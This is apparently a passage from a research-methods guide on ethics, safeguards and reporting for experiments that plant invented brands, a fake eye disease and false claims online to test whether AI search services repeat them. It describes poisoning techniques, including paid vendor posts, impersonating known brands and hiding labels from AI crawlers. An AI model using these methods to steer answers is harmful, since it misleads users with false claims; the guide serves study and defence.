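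A small effect on answers to a common question can mislead more people than a large effect on answers to an obscure one. Hardly anyone except the researchers would have asked about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, so its high citation rate probably misled few people. The articles on whether AI will replace junior programmers had far less influence, with markers in about 1% of the first week's answers, but many people wonder about that question. If 1,000 people a day asked these services about it, a 1% rate over the 11 days that the articles were online would give 110 misleading answers.

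These experiments can also burden platforms. To find out which sites accept posts from newcomers, Liu and colleagues tried to open three accounts on each of 22 sites and publish up to 20 harmless test posts from each account. This could have produced 1,320 posts, but the actual number was lower because many sites limited posting or blocked the accounts.

### What deletion leaves behind

Teams often promise to remove their material after an experiment, but AI services can keep citing it once it is gone. Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 of their articles on day 11. Four days later, Doubao was still citing the ones about the invented concept, and several other services also cited them occasionally after the deletion. Citations of the opinion articles had stopped by day 12.

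Most citations of the keyboard articles before the deletion came from Qwen, while those after it came from Yuanbao and Doubao. Yuanbao hadn't cited the articles in the first week, so a service may start citing a page only shortly before it disappears, or even afterwards.

The team suggests that stored copies, slow index updates or outdated retrieval records may explain why the citations lasted. Measurements stopped on day 15, so the citations lasted at least four days and possibly longer. A team can therefore promise to delete its pages, but not to remove their contents from AI answers, which depend on other companies' servers.

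In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) measured how long some of these copies last. They had AI search tools read pages on their own websites, then changed the pages and asked again. OpenAI's answers began to reflect the new text after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's could stay out of date for a day or more. Even after OpenAI's tool had fetched the new version, about 60% of its follow-up answers still gave the old text. For about 90 public homepages that change often, 7% of Anthropic's answers came from a copy more than a week old.

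These experiments show that outdated copies are common on other services. They can't explain why Doubao kept citing the missing articles, because they didn't include Doubao, changed pages instead of deleting them, and gave the tools the exact address.

Website owners can't do much through their settings to stop AI companies' tools from fetching and reusing copies of their pages. OpenAI's and xAI's tools ignored Cache-Control, an instruction that tells other computers how long they may reuse a copy of a page, and Anthropic's mostly ignored it. OpenAI and xAI also ignored robots.txt, the file that asks automated visitors to stay away, so a team that wants to keep a test page private needs a password. Copies fetched through the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were also used to answer other customers who asked about the same page, so a researcher's test question can store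 a copy that is later used in a stranger's answer.

If ten services each answer five questions in a final check and none of the 50 answers contains a trace of the articles, the true rate of answers with traces could still be as high as 7.1% (by the formula for zero successes, assuming independent answers). Checks on several days and with differently worded questions would be more convincing.

Liu and colleagues had a more careful clean-up plan than most. They logged the address and deletion time of every post they controlled, added visible disclaimers to posts they could still edit, looked for copies elsewhere, and asked all ten services about the topics again afterwards. They point out that this last step measures what AI answers contain, not whether archives and mirror sites still have the text. The weakest part of the plan was the deadline, which allowed four weeks for deletion after each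 phase of the study. A post from a seven-day test could have stayed online for 35 days, 28 of them after the last useful measurement.

### Xarumei's celebrities and insider

Makosiewicz wanted to show companies how easily a stranger could change AI answers about them. The threat is realistic, and testing it required false stories that contradicted the official page, but those stories didn't need to mention real people. The planted blog post claimed endorsements from Emma Stone and Elon Musk, although the invented founders, addresses and production figures were enough to identify which story a model had used. Makosiewicz reports no result that depended on the endorsements.

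The Reddit post is a harder case. It was an "ask me anything" discussion in which a supposed insider invited questions about Xarumei. Makosiewicz chose Reddit because Ahrefs had found that AI services cite it especially often, so posting the same text on a private site would have tested something different. However, Reddit's members hadn't agreed to take part, and anyone who asked the insider a question was talking to a fictional character. Members can object strongly to such deception. In 2025, the moderators of Reddit's r/changemyview forum complained after researchers from the University of Zurich revealed that they had secretly posted AI-written comments there to study persuasion, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

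A closed test could have answered much of Makosiewicz's question. A team could have put the four conflicting accounts in a private collection, labeled one as a Reddit discussion and another as a Medium article, and asked a model the same 56 questions to see which account its answers followed. The team could also have easily varied the amount of detail in each account. This wouldn't have shown whether deployed services find the posts on their own, but testing that would have required only one harmless page.

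Makosiewicz's article doesn't mention labeling the planted pages, removing them or getting an ethics review. It ends by advising companies to monitor what others write about them, and the tools it suggests include Ahrefs' own products. This commercial interest is a good reason to have someone outside the company approve the design, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

### Thirteen posts on someone else's accounts

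Adverts for generative engine optimisation don't prove that it works, and readers can rarely tell whether somebody paid for an ordinary web page, so Liu and colleagues bought the service. They approached a vendor as researchers who wanted attention for a recent publication, and supplied an invented imaging technique called PedoSAT photoacoustic cryo-microtomography.

The team paid a vendor $14 at 18:16. By 18:44 the vendor had published 13 posts on five Chinese platforms, and an hour later Doubao cited one of them and repeated its markers. One purchase can't show how often such services succeed, but this one documents every step from payment to AI answer, which none of the team's other experiments could.

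The vendor published the text through accounts with a history of posts about unrelated businesses, and the researchers could not edit or delete anything on those accounts. They asked the vendor and the platforms to delete the text and recorded which pages were still reachable. They argue that the topic was harmless and involved no real product, person or institution. That is mostly convincing, though a student could still come across PedoSAT and take it for a real technique. The purchase also deceived the vendor and spent money, though only $14, on the kind of publishing that the study warns about.

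A team could avoid most of this by giving the vendor true text, such as an accurate summary of one of the team's old papers, with an unusual but truthful phrase as the marker. Any posts that were never deleted would then leave no false information behind. The team would have to check beforehand that the phrase appears in no answers, as Liu and colleagues did with the markers for their opinion topic. It could also get a written agreement that the vendor will delete the posts, and pay part of the fee only after deletion, although an unusual contract might make the vendor behave differently.

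### An invented disease in a medical journal

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease instead of a brand, to show students how chatbots get information from text on the web. The disease, bixonimania, supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids in people who spend too long in front of screens. In early 2024, the research team published two blog posts about it and then two preprints, which are papers that no journal has reviewed.

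The preprints contained many warnings that they were fake. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström lists a lead author whose name translates as "the Lying Loser", a non-existent university, and an acknowledgement thanking colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. One preprint included the sentence "This entire paper is made up." The team also consulted physicians and patients about how to limit the harm.

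Chatbots repeated the claims anyway. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in Nature, says that Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "intriguing and relatively rare" in April 2024, and that Gemini attributed it to blue light. NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition* reports that Perplexity gave a prevalence of one in 90,000. Osmanovic Thunström describes this as a lesson about training data, but web search probably explains the earliest answers better, because they came only a few weeks after the claims went online, which is very little time to train and release a new model.

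The disease also entered the scientific literature. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), published in the journal Cureus, studied 250 real patients with dark circles around their eyes. It described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition linked to blue light, and cited one of the preprints as its fourth reference. The description appears in a passage about screen time. Patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours a day in front of screens, compared with 3.1 hours for mild cases, and the invented disease offered an explanation for this correlation.

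The journal's editor-in-chief retracted the paper 16 months later. *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026) cites three irrelevant references, including the one to a fictitious disease, as the reason the editors no longer trusted the paper's accuracy or origins. The authors disagree with the decision. It's unclear how they found the preprint. In *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, Reuther (2026) suspects that some researchers let AI collect references and never read them, but neither the paper nor the retraction notice establishes that this happened here.

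The planted text contributed to the withdrawal of a study of 250 people who had given their time, but the authors who cited it and the reviewers who let it through were also responsible. Osmanovic Thunström also believes that the citation in a reviewed journal made chatbots more confident that the disease was real.

The preprints carried obvious warnings, which is the main defence of the experiment, but a person who asked a chatbot about sore eyes saw only the answer. Osmanovic Thunström reports that chatbots usually suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions first, and bixonimania only after the user had ruled those out. That reduces the danger that someone neglects a treatable infection. No source describes a patient who was harmed, but these conversations are private, so nobody can count such cases.

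Reuther asks whether the researchers should have left the fake preprints online. The server has since removed both. It would have been safer to use a private collection to test whether models detect a paper's own statement that it is made up. That test couldn't have shown that a medical journal would print the claim, but the team hadn't set out to test journals, and health is a poor subject for accidental findings of this kind.

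The fake university was in Nova City, California, the same imaginary city as Xarumei's workshop. This may be a coincidence, but a model that finds both sets of pages could take each as evidence that the city exists.

### Ethics review when nobody is formally a subject

A university ethics board may decide that a live-web test does not need its review. US federal rules define a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information by interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. A team that only publishes a page and records chatbots' answers does neither. This changes if people respond to the page. For example, a team that starts a forum discussion and analyses the replies is collecting information about the people who wrote them.

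A project can cause harm even if it doesn't count as human research. In a University of Minnesota study, researchers sent deliberately flawed code to the volunteers who maintain Linux. The university's review board decided that the study was not human research, but the volunteers felt deceived. In 2021 they banned contributions from the university, and the researchers withdrew their paper.

The Menlo Report, a 2012 guide to ethics in computer research from the US Department of Homeland Security, is more useful here. It asks researchers to respect people affected by a study who are not its targets. Liu and colleagues drew on it when designing their safeguards. A company without an ethics board can ask an outsider with no stake in the result to read the planned texts and list everyone who might come across them.

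### Platform terms and the law

Website terms often prohibit spam, impersonation and multiple accounts, and AI services may forbid automated collection of their answers. Liu and colleagues tried to stay within the rules "to the best of our understanding", but did not obtain a formal compliance review. Their articles had a standard structure with at least three signs of authority, such as statistics or quotations, and some described things that don't exist. A platform could reasonably object to such articles even if the accounts were genuine. Asking the platform for permission is safest, though it may change how the platform treats the posts.

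Consumer law mainly covers businesses that promote or sell something. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to traders' dealings with consumers, so it probably doesn't cover a university with nothing to sell. It is less clear whether it covers a marketing company that uses an experiment to attract customers. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bars businesses from writing testimonials that falsely imply a person used a product, and it explicitly covers celebrity testimonials. It is uncertain whether the rule applies to a paperweight that nobody can buy, but researchers can easily avoid the question by leaving celebrities out.

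Trademark claims usually require someone to use a name in trade in a way likely to confuse buyers. Researchers can lower the risk by searching for existing uses of the name and by selling nothing. A false endorsement can lead to a separate claim by the person named.

In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers accessing computers to find or fix security flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. Publishing a false article on an open platform isn't hacking, so a brand experiment may not need this protection or qualify for it. The policy also doesn't stop a platform from suing or closing an account.

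In 2024, a group led by Shayne Longpre called on AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. That year, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI research from the ban on bypassing technical locks, partly because it saw the companies' control of their own platforms, rather than the ban, as the obstacle. A promise from an AI company would cover only its own service, not the forum where the planted text appears. Rules also differ between countries, so a team planning a live-web test should get legal advice wherever it publishes.

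### Deciding whether to publish

The following steps are in order, because an early one can make the rest unnecessary.

1. Write down the question and ask whether a closed test can answer it. Whether a claim persuades a model, or which of several sources it believes, rarely needs the open web. Whether and how soon a service finds a new page does.

2. Choose a subject where a wrong answer costs little. Liu and colleagues excluded health, finance, politics, public safety and anything aimed at vulnerable people. Burke's invented deodorant shows how easily a shopping test can approach one of these, since a reader with sensitive skin could act on the site's comparison of ingredients without buying anything.

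3. Make no claims about real people, institutions or competing products. If the test needs an expert or a critic, invent one whose name passes the same searches as the brand's.

4. Sell nothing and collect no personal data. A price can appear on the page if the test requires it, but the page should have no checkout, newsletter form or visitor tracking. Basic server logs are useful for seeing when AI services visit, and the team can delete visitors' addresses from them soon afterwards.

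5. Label the page if the label won't ruin the test. The bixonimania preprints suggest that some models repeat a text even when it admits to being false. If a label would change the result, a team can show it only to human visitors on its own site. Chen and colleagues found that the tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI didn't read text that a page adds with JavaScript, the code that runs in a visitor's browser. Google's search crawler can run such code, so this method might affect results from Gemini. It also does nothing for people who see only the AI answer.

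6. Set the stopping rules before publishing. These should include a fixed end date and the events that end the test early, such as an attempted purchase, a question from a member of the public, a copy on another website, or an answer that connects the brand with health or safety. One person should have the authority to take everything down without consulting the others.

7. Keep control of every page. Use the team's own accounts and domain, record all addresses, and avoid vendors that won't agree to delete their posts.

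8. Plan the correction as well as the removal. NDTV reports that chatbots changed their answers about bixonimania after Osmanovic Thunström revealed the experiment. For a name that has spread, a page explaining that it was invented gives AI services something accurate to find, while deletion leaves only the copies. For a name that nobody has noticed, a correction may just draw attention to it, and deletion is probably enough.

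If the team decides to correct a page, it should replace the text at the same address without deleting the page first. Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's tool could keep treating a page as missing for at least 11 hours after it was restored, and would have missed a correction posted there during that time. The team should then repeat its test questions over several weeks, tell the affected services about any false claims that persist, and keep paying for the domain so that nobody else can take over the brand's address.

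## Reporting the experiment

Other researchers can judge a live-web test only from the written report and the saved answers. They can rerun a closed test, but only if the report gives the exact models, prompts and product descriptions.

### What to include

| Item | What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Supplied text, live web or training data; how often the model actually searched | The same text can have different effects in each setting |
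| Screening | The date, questions and answers for each name and model | A later model may know a name that an earlier one didn't |
| Model and interface | The full version name, the settings, and whether the team used an API or the consumer app | Products with similar names can behave differently |
| Dates, place and account | Start and end dates, country, language and account type | Services change over time and may adapt answers to the user |
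| Prompts | Every wording, including hidden instructions | Small changes in wording can change the sources and the answer |
| Order control | How the team assigned names and list positions | An early position can look like an effect of the text |
| Calls | How many the team planned, made and could use, with a reason for each loss | Missing answers can bias the result |
| Null results | Every text, service and question the team tried | One success in 20 attempts may be luck |
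| AI assistance | Which models wrote texts or questions, or graded answers | A model may favour its own writing |
| Funding and interests | Who paid, and what they sell | Readers can look harder at choices that favour the seller |

Describing the setting as "web search on" is too vague, because a model that can search doesn't always do so. When search was available in Monaco and colleagues' audit, GPT-5.5 used it in 98% of calls, Perplexity in all of them, and Gemini in only 44%.

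Model names can also be vague. The main text of Chu and Hou's paper refers to "Claude Sonnet", which covers several generations, and an appendix identifies it as version 4.6. The paper lists GPT-4o-mini without a date, and a provider can redirect an undated name to a newer version. It's safer to save the version name that the service returns with each answer.

Their count of calls is a good example to follow. They planned 720 calls for the first skincare test, never made 48 of them, and couldn't identify the choice in two answers, which left 670 usable answers. Without that breakdown, a reader might suspect that the 50 missing answers were refusals.

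Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, show why a report should include the exact wording of its questions. They paraphrased 30 questions and put both versions to seven OpenAI and Google models. With the Gemini models, every paraphrase changed the set of websites cited. Some of that change might occur even with identical wording, so a report should also include how much answers vary when the team repeats the same question.

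The team should save more data than it publishes. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of GEO research, recommends saving raw answers, citations, times, locations and account types, along with the rules for treating different web addresses as the same page. Changing those rules can change the cite rate even if the answers stay the same.

Null results are easiest to report when the team has written down its hypotheses. Monaco and colleagues tested 14 hypotheses and found full support for six. Reporting only those six would have left out the finding that rewriting a page hardly helps.

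### Commercial interests

Many live-web tests come from companies that sell AI visibility services or tracking tools, including Ahrefs and SE Ranking. These companies have the tools and the audience to run such tests, but they also profit if readers conclude that AI answers are easy to influence and need constant monitoring. Besides the author's employer, a useful disclosure includes what the company sells, whether the article recommends it, and whether the company would have published a null result.

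Commercial interest can also affect how other companies report on a test. Dataiads, which sells product-data services, warns that the Morrowen experiment "is not a growth hack to copy", then addresses potential customers: brands that want more visibility in ChatGPT.

Wen and colleagues compared five academic studies with the published descriptions of four GEO firms. Four of the studies ran entirely offline, and the fifth, by Nestaas and colleagues, restricted the search to the team's own website. All five assumed that the altered text was already among the pages the model could use. The firms, by contrast, work on live services, spread text over several websites and track brands for long periods, but they disclose little about their methods.

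The comparison covers only a few studies, and its account of the firms comes from their own websites and blogs. Liu and colleagues have since filled part of the gap with live tests on ten services. Wen and colleagues suggest asking a fixed set of questions every day for two weeks, with weekly follow-ups, and reporting how long citations last. They estimate that this audit would cost about $50 to $300 through public APIs. A company could publish the same measurements without revealing how it writes its texts.

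### Wording the main claim

"ChatGPT recommends a fake brand" is true of Burke's test of Morrowen, the invented deodorant, but it suggests that an ordinary shopper would see the brand. A more accurate version would be:

> Within 30 days of Morrowen's launch, ChatGPT with web search on put the invented deodorant first in all four answers to two narrow questions, but did not name it in answers to 13 broader questions. If the four answers were independent, the exact 95% lower limit on the success rate for the narrow questions would be 39.8%.

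However, the four answers aren't independent. Each question produced two of them, and if ChatGPT found Morrowen's page comparing baking soda and magnesium for one answer, it would probably find it again for the other. All four answers also depended on the same small website. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5, the design effect is 1.5, so the four answers are worth about 2.7 independent ones. The lower limit then falls to roughly 25%. *Into ChatGPT's Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work* reports the four answers but not how many questions produced them, so readers can't make this correction.

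Even the corrected limit is weak evidence about other narrow questions, because Burke wrote the site around particular search terms and the two successful questions closely matched its subject. A team can generalise to narrow questions only if it draws them from a wider set without favouring the ones its page answers best.

A report can likewise say that the invented brand "did not appear in 13 broader questions", but "cannot appear in broader questions" goes too far. If those 13 were a random sample of broad questions, the true success rate could still be as high as 24.7%.

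A headline can't fit all this, but "ChatGPT recommended a fake deodorant in answers to two narrow questions" includes the main limit. Retellings quickly lose details. Morrowen ranked above a clinically tested brand in one answer, and MediaPost summarized this as "brands in clinical trials in some cases". WPPoland's *AI experiment* says the Xarumei test "flooded the web" with false stories, but there were three planted pages besides the company's own site. It also presents GPT-4 as one of the manipulated models, although both versions of ChatGPT repeated planted claims in under 7% of answers. Putting the results for each model in the opening paragraph would make such mistakes less likely.

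Researchers can overstate their own results too. Chu and Hou describe the texts in their competition experiment as "legitimate marketing language", but in their ethics statement they put the same texts in the worst category, invented evidence that could be false advertising. The difference matters to a company deciding what to write, so a fair summary would be that a false clinical claim had a large effect and a vague mention of dermatologists had a small one.

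### What to release and what to hold back

Research on influence is dual-use because its results can help people detect manipulation or carry it out. Three closed-test papers discuss this risk but still release most of their material. Liu and colleagues, who published on the live web, withhold more.

| Study | Misuse that concerns the researchers | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and Hou | Sellers could deceive consumers with invented evidence | Code, raw answers and every text as used |
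| Kriplani and Wang | Sellers could hide brand mentions in ordinary articles | The insertion method, its prompts and the test collection |
| Monaco and colleagues | Sellers could pass off a page as a known brand's | Code, prompts, product pages and combined results |
| Liu and colleagues | Others could copy the choice of websites and the number of posts | Questions and combined results, but not the article templates or other tools that would make misuse easier |

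Chu and Hou argue that open reporting serves researchers and consumers better than secrecy. Kriplani and Wang stress that they used only invented brands and put nothing on the public web, and say their release will help people study detection and defences. Those precautions made the experiment safe, but they don't limit what others can do with the released method. Monaco and colleagues are the most specific about misuse. They point out that rewriting a page barely helps, but putting a known brand's name on it does. They don't recommend such impersonation and didn't test it on the live web.

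The best argument for full release is that it lets other people check the work. Readers need the exact wording of Chu and Hou's claims, for example, because the mild, medium and strong versions differ in several ways at once. The texts are also short and ordinary, so hiding them would hardly slow a dishonest seller. Liu and colleagues add that companies already sell this kind of influence, and that defenders need measurements to decide what to fix first.

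The case for withholding is stronger when a release would save a manipulator substantial work. Kriplani and Wang's results give a rough measure of this. Their method raised the mention rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points over writing five candidate sentences and keeping the best. That gain is modest, but people found their sentences promotional much less often than sentences from a single prompt, which makes them harder to spot. Kriplani and Wang leave testing defences to future work, so the benefit of releasing the full method is still uncertain.

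A list of websites that are easy to post on may be even more useful to a manipulator than templates, since any chatbot can write a plausible article. Liu and colleagues withhold their templates but name the websites they tested and describe how hard it is to post on each. Readers could learn the main result from the number of websites with low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting, which was 15 of 22. The team could have given the names only to the AI companies and the websites.

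A sensible default is to release the questions, neutral product descriptions, analysis code and models' answers. The team would share optimised texts, the prompts that produce them and target lists only with researchers who need them. It should check the answers before releasing them, because they may quote the withheld text.

The team can also publish a hash of each withheld file, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if even one character of the file changes. A researcher who later receives the file can use the hash to confirm that it is the one used in the experiment. For something short, such as a brand name, the team should add a long random string before calculating the hash, or someone could find the name by trying likely candidates.

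### Telling affected companies

Before publication, Liu and colleagues sent reports to all ten AI search services. Each report explained the method, the main findings and possible defences, such as limiting how much an answer relies on one website. Six companies or services acknowledged the report and said they would consider it in future work, but the paper doesn't report any resulting changes.

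A useful notice includes the planned publication date, along with the questions, times, answers and page addresses the company needs to trace the experiment in its own records. Security researchers often give companies 90 days to fix a software flaw before publishing, though a model's general tendency to rely on unsupported claims may take much longer to fix. Researchers should also notify the websites that hosted planted text, because AI companies can't remove posts or accounts from someone else's site.

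Notifying a company can spoil later measurements, because the company may block only the invented brand's name, and the problem would then look solved in a repeat test. The team should therefore finish its main measurements before giving notice, then check any fix with a name it hasn't disclosed. A method that works on one deployed service needs private notice, but a closed test that finds only a general tendency shared by many models may not.

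Conferences increasingly ask about these issues. USENIX Security, a major computer security conference, required its 2025 papers to discuss ethics and open science. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, requires a checklist that covers statistical uncertainty and safeguards for releasing risky material. Liu and colleagues' paper for the 2027 NDSS security symposium has sections on disclosure, dual use and the use of AI in the research. Wen and colleagues state in their paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML that they have no financial conflicts. Requirements change from year to year, so a team should read the current call for papers before collecting data, while it can still change the design.

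### When an invented name is no longer unknown

Publishing an experiment makes its invented names unsuitable for later tests, because models can find them by searching or learn them in training. Morrowen, for example, now appears in news stories. That exposure could raise a brand's recommendation rate by making the name familiar, or lower it by teaching the model that the brand is fake. A repeat test of bixonimania, the invented eye disease, would partly measure whether the model had learned from coverage such as Smithsonian magazine's article, whose headline states that scientists made the disease up.

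Public explanations don't reliably correct the answers either. The Donut (2026), a newsletter, found that Google's AI Overview still repeated Thomas Germain's invented hot-dog championship after several articles had explained the trick. For a later test, Germain switched to a new subject, a made-up list of hula-hooping traffic police. This avoids reusing a name but also changes the question, so any difference in results could come from the new name or the new question.

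Four precautions help.

The team should screen each name shortly before the test and again whenever it adds a model, because a name that passes with one model may not pass with a newer one. It should publish the screening dates and the models' answers.

**Held-back names.** The team can screen 20 names, randomly choose ten to publish, and keep the other ten for later. Suppose the published names had a recommendation rate of 30% in the original test and the held-back ones 26%. On a newer model, the rates are 42% and 28%. The estimated effect of publication is:

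(42 − 30) − (28 − 26) = 10 percentage points

Subtracting the change for the held-back names corrects for the newer model's general tendency to recommend unknown brands more often. The names stay secret only if the team also keeps them out of public code and uses services that don't train on its questions.

**Canary strings.** A canary string, the kind of identifier already suggested for training documents, lets AI developers filter out files that contain it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests from 2022, uses one. If a model can complete the string from its first half, it was probably trained on a copy of the files. The string protects only files that contain it, and only if developers filter for it, so a model can still learn a brand's name from a newspaper article.

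Once an invented brand's name has appeared in a paper, a news story or a model's unprompted answer, the team should stop using it as an unknown brand. It can still be useful for studying how models learn from publicity. Kriplani and Wang's public test collection will need replacement brands for the same reason, though its articles can stay the same.

### Correcting mistakes

Chu and Hou's corrections are a good example to follow. An earlier version of their paper reported that adding an invented clinical trial raised a product description's similarity to the shopper's request by 0.028. When that figure could not be reproduced from the released data, they replaced it with 0.003. The claim had seemed to help a product get through retrieval, but with the new figure, almost all of its benefit appears to come later, when the model chooses among the products.

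They also corrected their explanation of the 11 trials in which the real brand got through retrieval. They had written that a rival's claim raised its similarity score and displaced other brands, but the claim had lowered the score.

Another correction made a finding stronger. The paper had reported no significant difference between English and Chinese in the competition experiment, but the recalculated test gave a *p*-value of 0.007. Publishing corrections in both directions makes it easier to trust that the researchers weren't just protecting their main conclusions.

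In each case, the appendix gives the new result and describes what was wrong with the earlier version. That helps anyone who has already cited an old number. A dated list at the start of the paper would help even more, because many readers never open the appendices. The list should include changed conclusions as well as changed numbers.

Small errors deserve correction too. The swapped retrieval figures in Kriplani and Wang's paper don't change its conclusions, but a reader who quotes that passage will report the effect of matching a brand to an article's subject backwards. A one-line correction would fix this, and a script that copies results from the data into the text would prevent most such errors.
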